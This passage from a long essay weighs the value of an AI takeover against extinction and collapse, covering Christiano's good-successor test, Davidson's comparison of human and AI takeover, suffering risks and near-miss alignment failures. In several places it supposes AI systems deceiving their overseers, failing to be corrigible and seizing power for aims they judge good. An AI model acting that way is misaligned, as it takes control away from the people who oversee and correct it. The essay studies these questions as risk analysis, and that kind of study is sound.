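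Neither man claimed to have studied the question thoroughly. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps one day on it, and doubted that the people whose judgement he would trust had spent three working years on it in total. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 is therefore one informed person's intuition, and a reader could reasonably start with a much wider range.

Greenblatt's preference for aliens could make *m* negative, meaning that a takeover would be worse than extinction without a successor. Suppose aliens would eventually use half of the resources that humanity leaves behind, and would create 70% as much value with them as humanity would have. The replaced share, *R*, is then 0.35. If AI systems would create 20% as much value as humanity and would keep the aliens out, *m* is (0.20 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or −0.23.

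### When unaligned AI would be a good successor

Christiano accepts that some unaligned AI systems could deserve to inherit the future. To find out which, he proposes a thought experiment:

1. Simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces an intelligent civilisation.
2. Stop when the civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours.
3. Test whether it is "nice", meaning that it would itself hand control to a civilisation in a simulation rather than accept a risk of extinction.
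4. If it passes, show it the real world and let it take over.

These beings would be unaligned in Christiano's sense, because nobody designed them to do what people want. But like us, they would have evolved, lived in societies and faced the same choice. Christiano uses the golden rule to argue for trusting them. If we might be the simulated civilisation in someone else's experiment, we should want the people running it to be generous, and we have reason to be generous ourselves.

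*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary partly written with GPT-4, notes that Christiano's post also relies on his doubt that moral value depends on extremely detailed facts about our civilisation. If he is right, values are less fragile than Yudkowsky claims, and a society with a different history could still create much of the value that ours would.

The test would be hard to carry out. A civilisation that realised it was in a simulation might pretend to be nice. One critic also argued that the testers couldn't simulate everything a civilisation would do after building its own AI, so they would have to predict the behaviour of alien societies they barely understood. Choosing a civilisation that always handed over control wouldn't be enough, since it might pass the universe to someone terrible.

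Christiano would prefer to build aligned AI even if a good successor were available, because people could then keep thinking before making an irreversible choice. He sees an unaligned but good successor as a possible backup plan if alignment proves too hard.

His conditions support a high *m* only for a successor that people had selected and tested. An AI system that seized power would have passed no such test, and might have gained control by deceiving the people checking it. A newsletter essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, draws a similar distinction. It favours eventually giving AI systems responsibility for most important decisions, and argues that the danger lies in choosing the wrong systems or handing over control in the wrong way. The future at 1 on the value scale may therefore also be run by AI systems, but with people's agreement.

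### How good a human-controlled future would be

Since *m* is a ratio, it also depends on how well people would use the future. MacAskill measures this against the best feasible future, one that is better than all but 1 in 10,000 of the ways things could go. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, but that if it does, its future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

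Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures. A society could end war, poverty and disease and still miss almost all of that value, for example by mistreating digital minds or by using distant galaxies for something of little worth. The essay finds that most plausible moral theories are "fussy", meaning only a few ways of using the available resources come close to the best. More reflection wouldn't necessarily make people's moral views easier to satisfy.

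Human control could also go badly for the AI systems themselves. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems whose interests matter, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. Making a system safe might involve confining it, altering its desires or shutting it down, which would usually be wrong to do to a person. If people stayed in charge by treating trillions of conscious AI workers this way, the future might be much worse than it seemed to the people in charge.

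It is also unclear whether human preferences are the right standard. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. AI systems that served human preferences perfectly would serve these people's preferences too, unless someone decided whose to exclude.

The table shows how *m* depends on both futures, assuming that extinction would leave nothing of value.

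| Value under AI, as a share of the best feasible future | *m* if human control achieves 1% | If it achieves 10% | If it achieves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |

An AI-controlled future worth 2% of the best possible future therefore has an *m* of 0.2 if human control would achieve 10%, and 0.04 if human control would achieve 50%. Two people who are equally pessimistic about AI can thus differ by a factor of five on *m* because they disagree about how well humans would do.

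Uncertainty about how well human control would go lowers *m* more than it might seem. If human control is equally likely to achieve 10% or 50%, its expected value is 30%, so *m* is 2 ÷ 30, or 0.07. Averaging the two possible values of *m*, 0.2 and 0.04, would give 0.12, which is too high because it gives too little weight to the case where people do very well and much more is at stake.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns against assuming that nobody will hit a target because it is narrow. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to make them. Suppose people have a 10% chance of reaching a future worth 90% of the best possible one, and otherwise get one worth 1%. The expected value is 9.9%, and over nine-tenths of it comes from success. If AI systems had no chance of success, *m* would be 0.10. With a 2% chance, their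 expected value would be about 2.8%, and *m* would be 0.28.

If the target is narrow, then *m* depends on whether humans or AI systems are more likely to aim at the right thing, so a narrow target is no reason to think that AI control would be about as good as human control. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that AI systems might find the correct moral view and act on it, but a system that gained power by cheating its overseers would be unlikely to do so.

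Another point in *Better Futures* raises *m*. MacAskill notes that a world that narrowly escapes a catastrophe is probably worse coordinated, or more vulnerable, than one that was never in danger. The same should apply to a world that narrowly prevents an AI takeover. If human control would achieve 10% on average but only 5% in worlds that come close to a takeover, then *m* is 0.4 rather than 0.2 for the takeovers that someone might prevent.

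A future worth only a tiny share of the best feasible one could still be wonderful by present standards. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests that even our own world, without its harm and pain, might achieve only a minute fraction of what is possible. So a flourishing civilisation could have an *m* of 0.04, and a fairly poor one could have an *m* of 0.2 if people would have achieved little themselves.

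### Takeover by people

A small group of people might also use AI to seize control of the world. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking this would be worse than a takeover by AI itself. He calls the work a rough research note and is less confident in it than in his usual publications.

Davidson first compares typical AI systems with typical people. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in humans, and everyday life still rewards subtler forms of both. But developers train AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor them much more closely than any society can monitor its members. He finds the models of early 2025 kinder and more patient than most people, and expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

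But a person or an AI system that seizes power isn't a random one. Davidson accepts that this could reverse the ranking, because we know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value. Suppose, using invented scores where higher is better, that people's values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while our estimate of an AI system's values is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those with scores below −1 would seize power, the average human who did so would score about −1.5 and the average AI system about −2.8, even though AI systems score higher than people overall.

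Davidson then argues that the cut-off is misleading. Whether an AI system seizes power may depend less on its goals than on whether it respects laws and people's decisions. A system could care about human welfare and take control because it thought it could promote welfare better. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system **corrigible**, meaning willing to let people correct it or turn it off, but they might still have given it good aims. If corrigibility and values were unrelated, AIs that took over would still score 1 on average. Davidson thinks they are related, so a takeover should moderately lower our opinion of the system's values.

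Takeover might select for worse traits in humans than in AI systems. He expects would-be dictators to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and more likely than AI systems to act from sadism or revenge. But some cruelty serves to gain or keep power, so a secure ruler with unlimited wealth might behave better than one who feared rivals. People might also make disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats or binding commitments, though a ruler who took advice from AI could avoid them.

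Training is the weakest part of Davidson's case, as he partly recognises. He expects developers to train future systems mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, with much less practice at being considerate. Those systems might learn to want steady progress, tidy code and no wasted time, and might fill the universe with something people consider nearly worthless. He suggests placing AI systems in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and developers would sometimes grade their conduct.

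A callous ruler may also create more value than an indifferent AI. Most people enjoy friendship, games and beauty, and even a selfish dictator might let others have them once he gave up nothing by doing so. Davidson expects AI systems to learn human concepts and pursue recognisable goals, but they could know what people value without valuing it themselves. His comparison is more persuasive for cruelty than for waste, since people seem more likely than AI systems to cause harm on purpose but less likely to neglect what matters.

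His argument matters for *m* mainly because the future assigned a value of 1 includes possible human takeovers. Suppose that without an AI takeover there is a 25% chance that a small group seizes power and achieves 4% of the best feasible value, and a 75% chance that power stays widely shared and people achieve 20%. The expected value is 16%. An AI takeover also worth 4% would then have an *m* of 0.25, although it would be no worse than the human takeover. A safety measure that made AI systems obey whoever controlled them would add no value in cases where it only replaced an AI takeover with a coup.

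### How high *m* would have to be

On the value scale, an AI takeover is better than extinction without a successor if *m* is above 0. It is better than a collapse if *m* is above 1 − *L*, because a collapse leaves 1 − *L* of the future's expected value. The table uses four estimates of *L* from earlier sections. The last two columns show how many percentage points the risk of collapse would have to fall, (1 − *m*) ÷ *L*, to offset one extra percentage point of takeover risk.

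| Collapse loss, *L* | *m* needed for takeover to be better than collapse | Points of collapse risk per point of takeover risk if *m* = 0 | If *m* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10: a 10% chance of never rebuilding and no other loss | 0.90 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.22: the worked example of repeated collapses | 0.78 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.44: Arepo's pessimistic case | 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.96: the highest guess from a user of Arepo's calculator | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.83 |

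With Greenblatt's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for *m*, a takeover would be worse than a collapse unless *L* were above 0.7 to 0.9. Few estimates of *L* are that high. Barnett's argument could reverse the ranking, since an *m* near 1 would make a takeover better for the long-term future than almost any collapse, whatever it did to the people alive at the time.

Smaller disagreements about *m* affect the badness of a takeover less than they appear to. Raising *m* from 0.02 to 0.2 makes the AI-controlled future ten times as valuable but lowers the badness of a takeover only from 0.98 to 0.8. To halve that badness, *m* would have to reach about 0.5. This would require either that the AI systems share much of what people value or that a human-controlled future would have wasted most of its potential.

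## Suffering risks and outcomes worse than extinction

Most published guesses for *m*, the value of a future under misaligned AI, fall between 0 and 1. But a future dominated by suffering would be worth less than 0, with no obvious lower limit, so even a small chance of one can change the result of a net-risk calculation.

A **suffering risk**, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large compared with the future suffering that people should expect and could influence. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all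 the suffering on Earth so far.

Neither definition requires the future to be worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. That would be an s-risk, but there would still be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Sotala and Gloor therefore separate three cases:

- **Astronomical suffering:** at some point, part of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
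- **Net suffering:** at some point, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- **Pan-generational net suffering:** mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

Classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering, or a period of net suffering, in exchange for a much larger number of happy lives. They would always want to avoid pan-generational net suffering, which is the closest of the three to a suffering-dominated future. The two can still differ, because counting lives ignores the intensity of the suffering and happiness in them, and the suffering of a tortured minority could outweigh the happiness of a majority whose lives were only mildly pleasant.

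### How suffering on this scale could arise

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause: unintended side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes such as the lives of wild animals. Four routes to s-risks matter most for a decision about AI.

An AI system that took over might cause suffering as a by-product of its work. It might build vast numbers of robots and software agents to work for it. Pain evolved in animals because it guides behaviour, so it might also be the simplest way to control those workers. Sotala and Gloor add that positive emotions may be less useful to such a system. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific responses, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build up an individual's skills and resources. A system designing workers for obedience might therefore give them only negative emotions.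 It might also run simulations of people or of evolution for research, and the simulated minds could suffer. Such suffering could be common if simple programs can suffer, but it may be rare if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

A powerful agent could create suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to force concessions from a rival that cares about suffering, even if the agent itself isn't cruel.

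Rulers with advanced technology could keep their enemies alive and punish them indefinitely. People might fill computer games with conscious characters who exist only to be hurt. Sotala and Gloor think that if an AI system gave everyone alive their own planet or galaxy, with no rules about its use, some people would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty on a huge scale.

An AI system that tried to learn human values could get them almost right but give too much weight to bad ones. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they considered the "improper" dreams it might cause worse than the pain. A system that treated such a belief as an important human value could cause enormous suffering while pursuing something close to a utopia.

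All four could happen under human control, where cruelty seems more likely. People could also cause suffering as a by-product, as they already do on farms. They slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, mostly without wanting them to suffer. An AI system that faithfully served present human values might treat digital minds the same way. Competition could also lead to suffering, because a company that treated its digital workers kindly might go out of business if anxious workers turned out to be more productive than contented ones.

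Technology could also reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the view that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so cheap meat grown from cells could end factory farming even if people's values stayed the same. A well-designed superintelligence might also prevent harmful competition and cruelty. Building AI could therefore lower the risk of a suffering-dominated future as well as raise it, and the net risk is the difference between these two effects.

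A civilisation that rebuilt after a collapse would face the same dangers once it regained advanced technology. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that rebuilding might produce worse values and more dangerous arms races, in which case shelters that helped humanity survive could make the expected future worse. OscarD is more hopeful about values after a recovery, which is some evidence against this.

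Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely these outcomes are. Althaus and Gloor point out that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 1% chance, would give a 9.6% chance of at least one occurring. But the routes may not be independent, and a future with astronomical suffering may contain even more happiness. Sotala and Gloor also discuss Carl Shulman's argument that even weak benevolence could make the total positive, if a civilisation can produce intense pleasure as efficiently as intense pain and slightly more of its members want to produce pleasure.

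### The near-miss argument

An AI system with completely alien goals might cause less suffering than one with nearly human goals. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik compares a system whose only goal is to make paperclips with one that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but has a slightly wrong definition of happiness. The paperclip maximiser would have little reason to create minds like ours. The other system might create trillions of them, all with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia, which Tomasik calls a **near miss**.

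His most extreme example is a system that represents human values perfectly but has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it works to produce whatever people consider worst. He regards this as a toy example, and programmers could guard against it by checking each other's work. But similar mistakes happen. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that a hacker's email was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate", which did harm that a correct reply or complete gibberish would not have done.

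The danger can make a safety measure harmful even if it usually works. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a takeover that leaves an empty universe by 10 percentage points. Of those points, 9 become success, worth 1, and 1 becomes a near miss, worth −*s*. The empty takeover was worth 0, so the change in expected value is:

0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × *s* = (9 − *s*) ÷ 100

The measure helps only if *s* is below 9. If *s* were 49, making the near miss 50 times as bad as extinction, the measure would lower the future's expected value by 0.40. At that value, it would be worth using only if near misses made up less than 2% of the probability it moved.

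The threshold also depends on the value of the takeover. If the takeover would have been worth 0.2, the measure would help only if *s* were below 7. If it would have been worth −1, because the AI systems would have shut out a good successor, the measure would help for any *s* below 19.

Tomasik suggests that near-miss risk rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. A near miss requires an attempt at alignment that goes slightly wrong, so the risk is absent both with no alignment research and with perfect alignment. He doesn't conclude that alignment research is bad. The table uses invented numbers, with *s* set to 9.

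| Alignment effort | Success | Near miss | Empty takeover | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 50% | −0.50 |
| High | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.35 |
| Very high | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.86 |

Going from no alignment effort to a moderate amount makes the future worse, but any effort beyond that improves it. Given how developers already train AI systems, making no effort is probably no longer an option. People who worry about near misses therefore have some reason to want alignment done thoroughly, though nobody knows where current efforts fall in this range.

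A related calculation suggests that teaching AI systems to care about suffering could increase it. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A system that prevented all suffering would remove only that millionth, while one with the opposite goal would create the maximum. Expected suffering would therefore rise if the chance of such a reversal were above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether it holds in practice.

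He also doubts that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. A system that understood people fairly well might at least avoid the worst agony, such as torture, while the paperclip maximiser would simulate it whenever that was useful. A system with a slightly wrong idea of consciousness might also create far fewer conscious minds than people would.

Some precautions could lower the risk without reducing safety elsewhere. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI system a modest fallback goal that replaces its main goal if the main goal fails certain checks. They also discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give a system a complete description of human values, so that no single error could make it pursue their opposite. The choice of fallback needs care, because a system whose only goal was to reduce suffering would be an easy target for threats.

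### Two reasons why *s* might be large

A future could have very low value because it contains a great deal of intense suffering, which is an empirical question, or because suffering deserves more weight than happiness, which is a moral question.

Sotala and Gloor cite evidence that bad experiences affect people more than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from disability or the death of a spouse, but the happiness gained from getting married mostly fades. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, suggest that evolution may have made the worst pain more intense than the greatest pleasure, but they point out that this wouldn't apply to designed digital minds. So we can infer little from people and animals about the minds that might make up most of the future.

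The moral question is about what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a **normative exchange rate**, the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose the expected future under human control contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. A near miss would contain 10 units of happiness and either 100 or 1,000 of suffering. If each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, then:

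*s* = (*w* × suffering in the near miss − 10) ÷ (100 − 5*w*)

| | *w* = 1 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the human future, in units | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| *s* if the near miss contains 100 units of suffering | 0.95 | 20 | 378 |
| *s* if it contains 1,000 units | 10 | 200 | 3,798 |

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would support the safety measure from the earlier example if the near miss contained 100 units of suffering, but not if it contained 1,000. Someone who gives suffering 10 times as much weight as happiness would reject it in both cases. The weight has a large effect because raising it makes the near miss worse and also lowers the value of the human future it is compared with. At a weight of 20, the human future is worth nothing and the value scale stops working. At any higher weight, extinction would be better than human survival.

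The ratio of happiness to suffering in the expected future therefore matters as much as the weight. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated it at a million to one. They think this is far too high but still expect more happiness than suffering, at least for people who weigh the two equally. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but vastly happy futures, so the future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

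### Suffering-focused ethics

**Suffering-focused ethics** covers moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor describe four ideas that can lead to it:

- Helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, so the priority is to help those whose lives are worst.
- Making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people.
- No amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture.
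- Happiness is only the absence of suffering. On this view, pleasure is good because it distracts us from cravings and discomfort, and a calm mind that wants nothing lacks nothing.

Giving priority to the worst off may raise *w* only from 1 to 3 or 10. But if nothing can outweigh torture, *w* is effectively infinite for the worst suffering, and a single torture victim could make a future worse than an empty one. Human extinction still wouldn't be ideal, because people could die in agony during the catastrophe and wild animals would go on suffering afterwards.

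The absolute versions have implications that few people accept. If happiness has no value of its own, painlessly ending a world of billions of wonderful lives to prevent one headache would be an improvement. A view that treats only torture as impossible to outweigh avoids this result, but it has to draw a line between two almost equally bad pains, where enough happiness could outweigh one and nothing could outweigh the other.

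Critics also suspect that the intuition arises because nobody can picture the happiness of a trillion people, so it may seem too small to outweigh one person's torture. Defenders reply that evolution has biased us in the other direction, since creatures that thought life wasn't worth its pain would have had fewer descendants. They also object that if happiness and suffering are weighed equally, a world with billions of tortured people could be better than one where everyone flourished, as long as it also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living.

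These arguments are stronger against an infinite weight on suffering than against a moderate one. Some plausible views treat suffering as more important than equally intense happiness, and others treat them as equal, but hardly anyone thinks suffering matters less. So someone who is unsure should probably lean a little towards the suffering-focused side. Giving 80% credence to a weight of 1 and 20% to a weight of 10 produces an average weight of 2.8, which would make the human future in the example worth 86 units, still far better than extinction. Averaging across moral views in this way is contested.

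### How the ranking can reverse

Extinction without a successor rules out both the best and the worst futures. A collapse that people might recover from leaves both possible. An AI takeover probably rules out the best futures, but it could make the worst ones more or less likely than under human control.

The table gives invented probabilities for what would follow each event. A good future is worth 1 and a suffering-dominated one is worth −*x*. The table includes takeovers that lead to suffering-dominated futures in order to show the full consequences of a takeover.

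| Event | Good future | Empty future | Suffering-dominated future | Value if *x* = 1 | If *x* = 10 | If *x* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.45 | −1.05 |
| Collapse | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.75 | −0.15 | −3.15 |
| Takeover, low risk of suffering | 0% | 98% | 2% | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Takeover, high risk of suffering | 0% | 80% | 20% | −0.20 | −2.00 | −8.00 |
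| Extinction without a successor | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *x* is 1, the order is roughly the one Parfit would expect, with collapse much better than extinction. If *x* is 10, collapse is worse than extinction, because the rebuilt civilisation would have twice the risk of a suffering-dominated future. The collapse loss, *L*, is then (0.45 + 0.15) ÷ 0.45, or 1.33, which is above its usual maximum of 1. If *x* is 40, even a future with no catastrophe is worse than both extinction and a takeover with a low risk of suffering.

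How takeovers rank depends on whether AI systems or people are more likely to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor think an indifferent superintelligence could cause far more suffering than an advanced human civilisation, whose members would have some interest in helping each other. But people might create many more conscious minds, and some people enjoy cruelty. I can't settle this from evidence about existing AI systems, because none has controlled a civilisation.

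### Whether preventing extinction makes the future better

In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz asked whether humanity's survival would be good for the long-term future on the total view. Extrapolating from today gave them no clear answer. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and many wild animals may too. Their model gave a positive result if they weighted beings of different species in proportion to their number of neurons, but a negative one if they used the square root of that number.

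For example, a human has about 85 billion neurons, so if moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, one human counts as much as 85,000 small animals with a million neurons each. If it is proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, one human counts as much as 292 of them. If 10,000 of these animals accompanied each happy human into space and suffered there, their suffering would equal 12% of the human's happiness on the first method and 34 times as much on the second.

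Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Powerful people or AI systems might share the values we would have after careful thought, or care about things that seem neutral to us, but they are much less likely to value exactly what we consider bad. Deliberate effort should therefore create more happiness than suffering, and the main danger is harm to powerless beings as a side effect. Even a little concern for those beings could prevent much of that harm.

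They give little weight to the hope that later generations could decide against settling space if it looked harmful. People wise enough to decide against it would probably have created a good future anyway, and cruel or indifferent rulers wouldn't stop. In a model where the future's value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to stop added only 0.07. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy master's thesis, reaches the same conclusion.

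Other considerations made them more optimistic about preventing extinction. Another civilisation might settle space in humanity's place and behave worse. Work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes that could put civilisation on a worse course, and it often encourages countries to cooperate. They concluded that preventing extinction is positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, but close to neutral on some.

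In 2021 a critic disputed in detail both their moral assumptions and their forecasts. The critic argued that a good future may require many things to go right, and that a single failure could be enough to cause severe suffering. If a good future needed five independent conditions, each 70% likely, it would have only a 17% chance. The critic also expected that the values that spread furthest would favour creating more life, whatever its quality. A one-in-a-million chance that people would spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths would add as much expected wildlife as Earth has now.

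If another civilisation has a probability *p* of replacing humanity, that possibility gives a pessimist a reason to prevent extinction only if the other civilisation's future would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as ours. This condition is demanding. At a probability of 50%, the other future would have to be more than twice as bad, and a civilisation that started later would reach fewer galaxies, which would limit the harm it could do.

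This critique weakens the claim that preventing extinction is good on almost any reasonable view, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction has negative expected value. Both sides rely on guesses about the motives of future beings, and they disagree most about how much weight suffering deserves. The critic wanted people to work on improving the future, but didn't call for an end to other efforts to prevent extinction.

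More recent work has also begun to compare the two kinds of effort. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) asked whether it is better to lower the risk of extinction or to improve the future if we survive. Extinction here meant the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. One contributor put the chance of that this century far below 1%, partly because surviving AI systems would count as intelligent life. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at about 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that without a global moratorium, there was about a 90% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere. He doubted that the AI systems left behind would matter morally.

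MacAskill also thought lock-in was considerably more likely than extinction this century, while the philosopher Andreas Mogensen was inclined to think extinction was at least as likely. If MacAskill is right, preventing terrible values from becoming permanent could matter more than preventing extinction. MacAskill added that few people would pay to make misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future after killing everyone, so a little extra work on that might achieve a lot. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value together, because lowering one risk may raise another.

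### Why pessimists have reason not to seek extinction

Most writers on s-risks deny that expecting more suffering than happiness commits someone to welcoming extinction. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, expects space settlement to increase total suffering, but recommends making such a future better rather than opposing the many people who hope for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise recommends that people who want humanity to survive and people who want to prevent suffering cooperate on work that serves both aims, since fighting each other would leave the future to those who care about neither.

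There is also a practical reason not to try to cause extinction. An attempt would be much more likely to fail, killing many people and leaving the survivors in a more violent world. In the table, if *x* is 40, a future with no catastrophe is worth −1.05 and a collapse is worth −3.15. Even on those very pessimistic assumptions, if failure meant a collapse, an attempt with less than a two-thirds chance of success would make the expected future worse.

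Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Althaus and Gloor describe a "moral parliament", in which each moral view has votes in proportion to how plausible someone finds it. Views that prioritize suffering would win substantial resources for reducing s-risks, but other views would have enough votes to oppose extinction. Extinction also could not be undone if the pessimists turned out to be wrong, which is a reason to keep the choice open even if the option value is small.

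A related argument starts from risk aversion. Suppose a gamble offers a 95% chance of a good future and a 5% chance of a future ten times as bad as the good one is good. If the good future is worth 1 and an empty future 0, the gamble has an expected value of 0.45, but a very risk-averse person might still prefer the empty future. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) examines and rejects an argument of this kind for strong precautions, possibly including hastening extinction.

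Judging that the future would be bad also doesn't give anyone the right to end it for others. Akova imagines that after an ecological collapse, the members of a dwindling population all agree that their future would be grim and choose a painless death. He thinks it might be wrong to stop them. He contrasts them with a small group that secretly releases a painless lethal gas, killing people who never consented.

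## How moral theories reorder the outcomes

Someone who adds up all the wellbeing the future might contain will care mostly about what follows a disaster. Many philosophers judge extinction differently. Some care only about how people die, and a few think an empty world would be an improvement. People who agree on every fact and probability can therefore rank a collapse, an extinction and an AI takeover in different orders.

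### Three positions on extinction

Views about extinction fall into three groups, which differ on the value of a world without people. On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. The absence of people afterwards makes it no worse, since nobody would exist to miss anything. On **further-loss views**, such as Parfit's, extinction is worse still because it also prevents future happy lives, discoveries and works of art. On **pro-extinctionist views**, a world without people would be better than one with them, although most pro-extinctionists think it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

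Nearly everyone agrees that a plague gets worse with each death as its toll climbs towards 100%. Equivalence theorists think the badness stops rising when the last person dies, further-loss theorists think it jumps, and pro-extinctionists think things start to improve.

If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone with drones and engineered diseases, all three camps would call it terrible. They would disagree if the superintelligence instead used honest, convincing arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person died peacefully about 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would have no objection, and most pro-extinctionists would be pleased. A further-loss theorist would still see a tragedy, and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

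Equivalence theorists would disagree about an instant and painless death for everyone. Those who agree with Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies would find nothing bad in such an extinction. Others think death harms people by taking away the years they would have had, so they would count 8 billion serious harms. Equivalence theorists can also think a slow extinction is worse than the deaths alone would make it, because the last generation would not have the comfort people take after an ordinary disaster in knowing that others will carry on.

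Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses pro-extinctionists with different reasons for their view. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life at all, while others point to the suffering that people inflict on animals. An AI takeover might be bad by both standards. AI systems that filled space with conscious machines would create more of the lives that Benatar regrets, and systems that boiled the oceans would kill the animals.

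People also disagree about what would count as human extinction. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds copied from human brains and running on computers. Someone who wants to conserve what exists now would ask how closely those minds resembled us, while someone who cares about good values surviving would ask whether their values had changed for reasons we could accept. By the second test, AI successors could count as a continuation of humanity if people had chosen them carefully, but probably not if the AIs had seized power.

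### Ranking four outcomes

The rankings below use four simplified outcomes:

- **Collapse:** A nuclear war kills 5 billion people and leaves 3 billion in hardship. Their descendants have a 90% chance of rebuilding a civilisation as good as ours would have been.
- **Painless extinction:** Everyone dies asleep, without warning.
- **Violent extinction:** Everyone dies over several months from weapons, disease and hunger.
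- **Takeover with survivors:** AI systems seize power without killing anyone. For the next 2 million years, 8 billion people at a time live comfortably on Earth but control nothing important. The AI systems create no other happiness or suffering.

Suppose also that a free humanity would have settled space and created a million times as much wellbeing as the people living under AI control.

On the **total view**, the collapse preserves 90% of the future's expected value, the takeover a millionth, and painless extinction none. Violent extinction is slightly worse than painless extinction because of the pain. The collapse is therefore far better than the other three outcomes, which are nearly equal. A prolonged collapse would be worse than painless extinction only if the lives that followed were bad on the whole, for example if the survivors' descendants never rebuilt and most lived in misery.

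A **person-affecting view** can give a very different order. Take a version that counts only people alive now, as Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence does. If each of the 8 billion has 40 good years left, they have 320 billion between them. Suppose that living without power makes life a tenth worse, that the war's survivors live half as well as before, and that an agonising death is as bad as a good year is good. In billions of good years, the totals are:

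- Takeover with survivors: 320 × 0.9 = 288
- Collapse: 3 × 40 × 0.5 − 5 = 55
- Painless extinction: 0
- Violent extinction: −8

The takeover now comes first. It would still come first if it killed half of humanity, as Greenblatt expects on average, because its total would be about 140. If it killed everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict, it would count as a violent extinction and come last.

The collapse ranks below painless extinction if the survivors' remaining years are on average less than about 4% as good as normal ones (5 ÷ 120). That could happen in a long famine under brutal warlords. Many people who hold person-affecting views also accept an asymmetry: it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. For them, centuries of miserable descendants would count against the collapse, and the eventual recovery would not count in its favor. Taken alone, the asymmetry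 seems to count against any future, since even a good one would contain some miserable lives. Mogensen disputes this implication.

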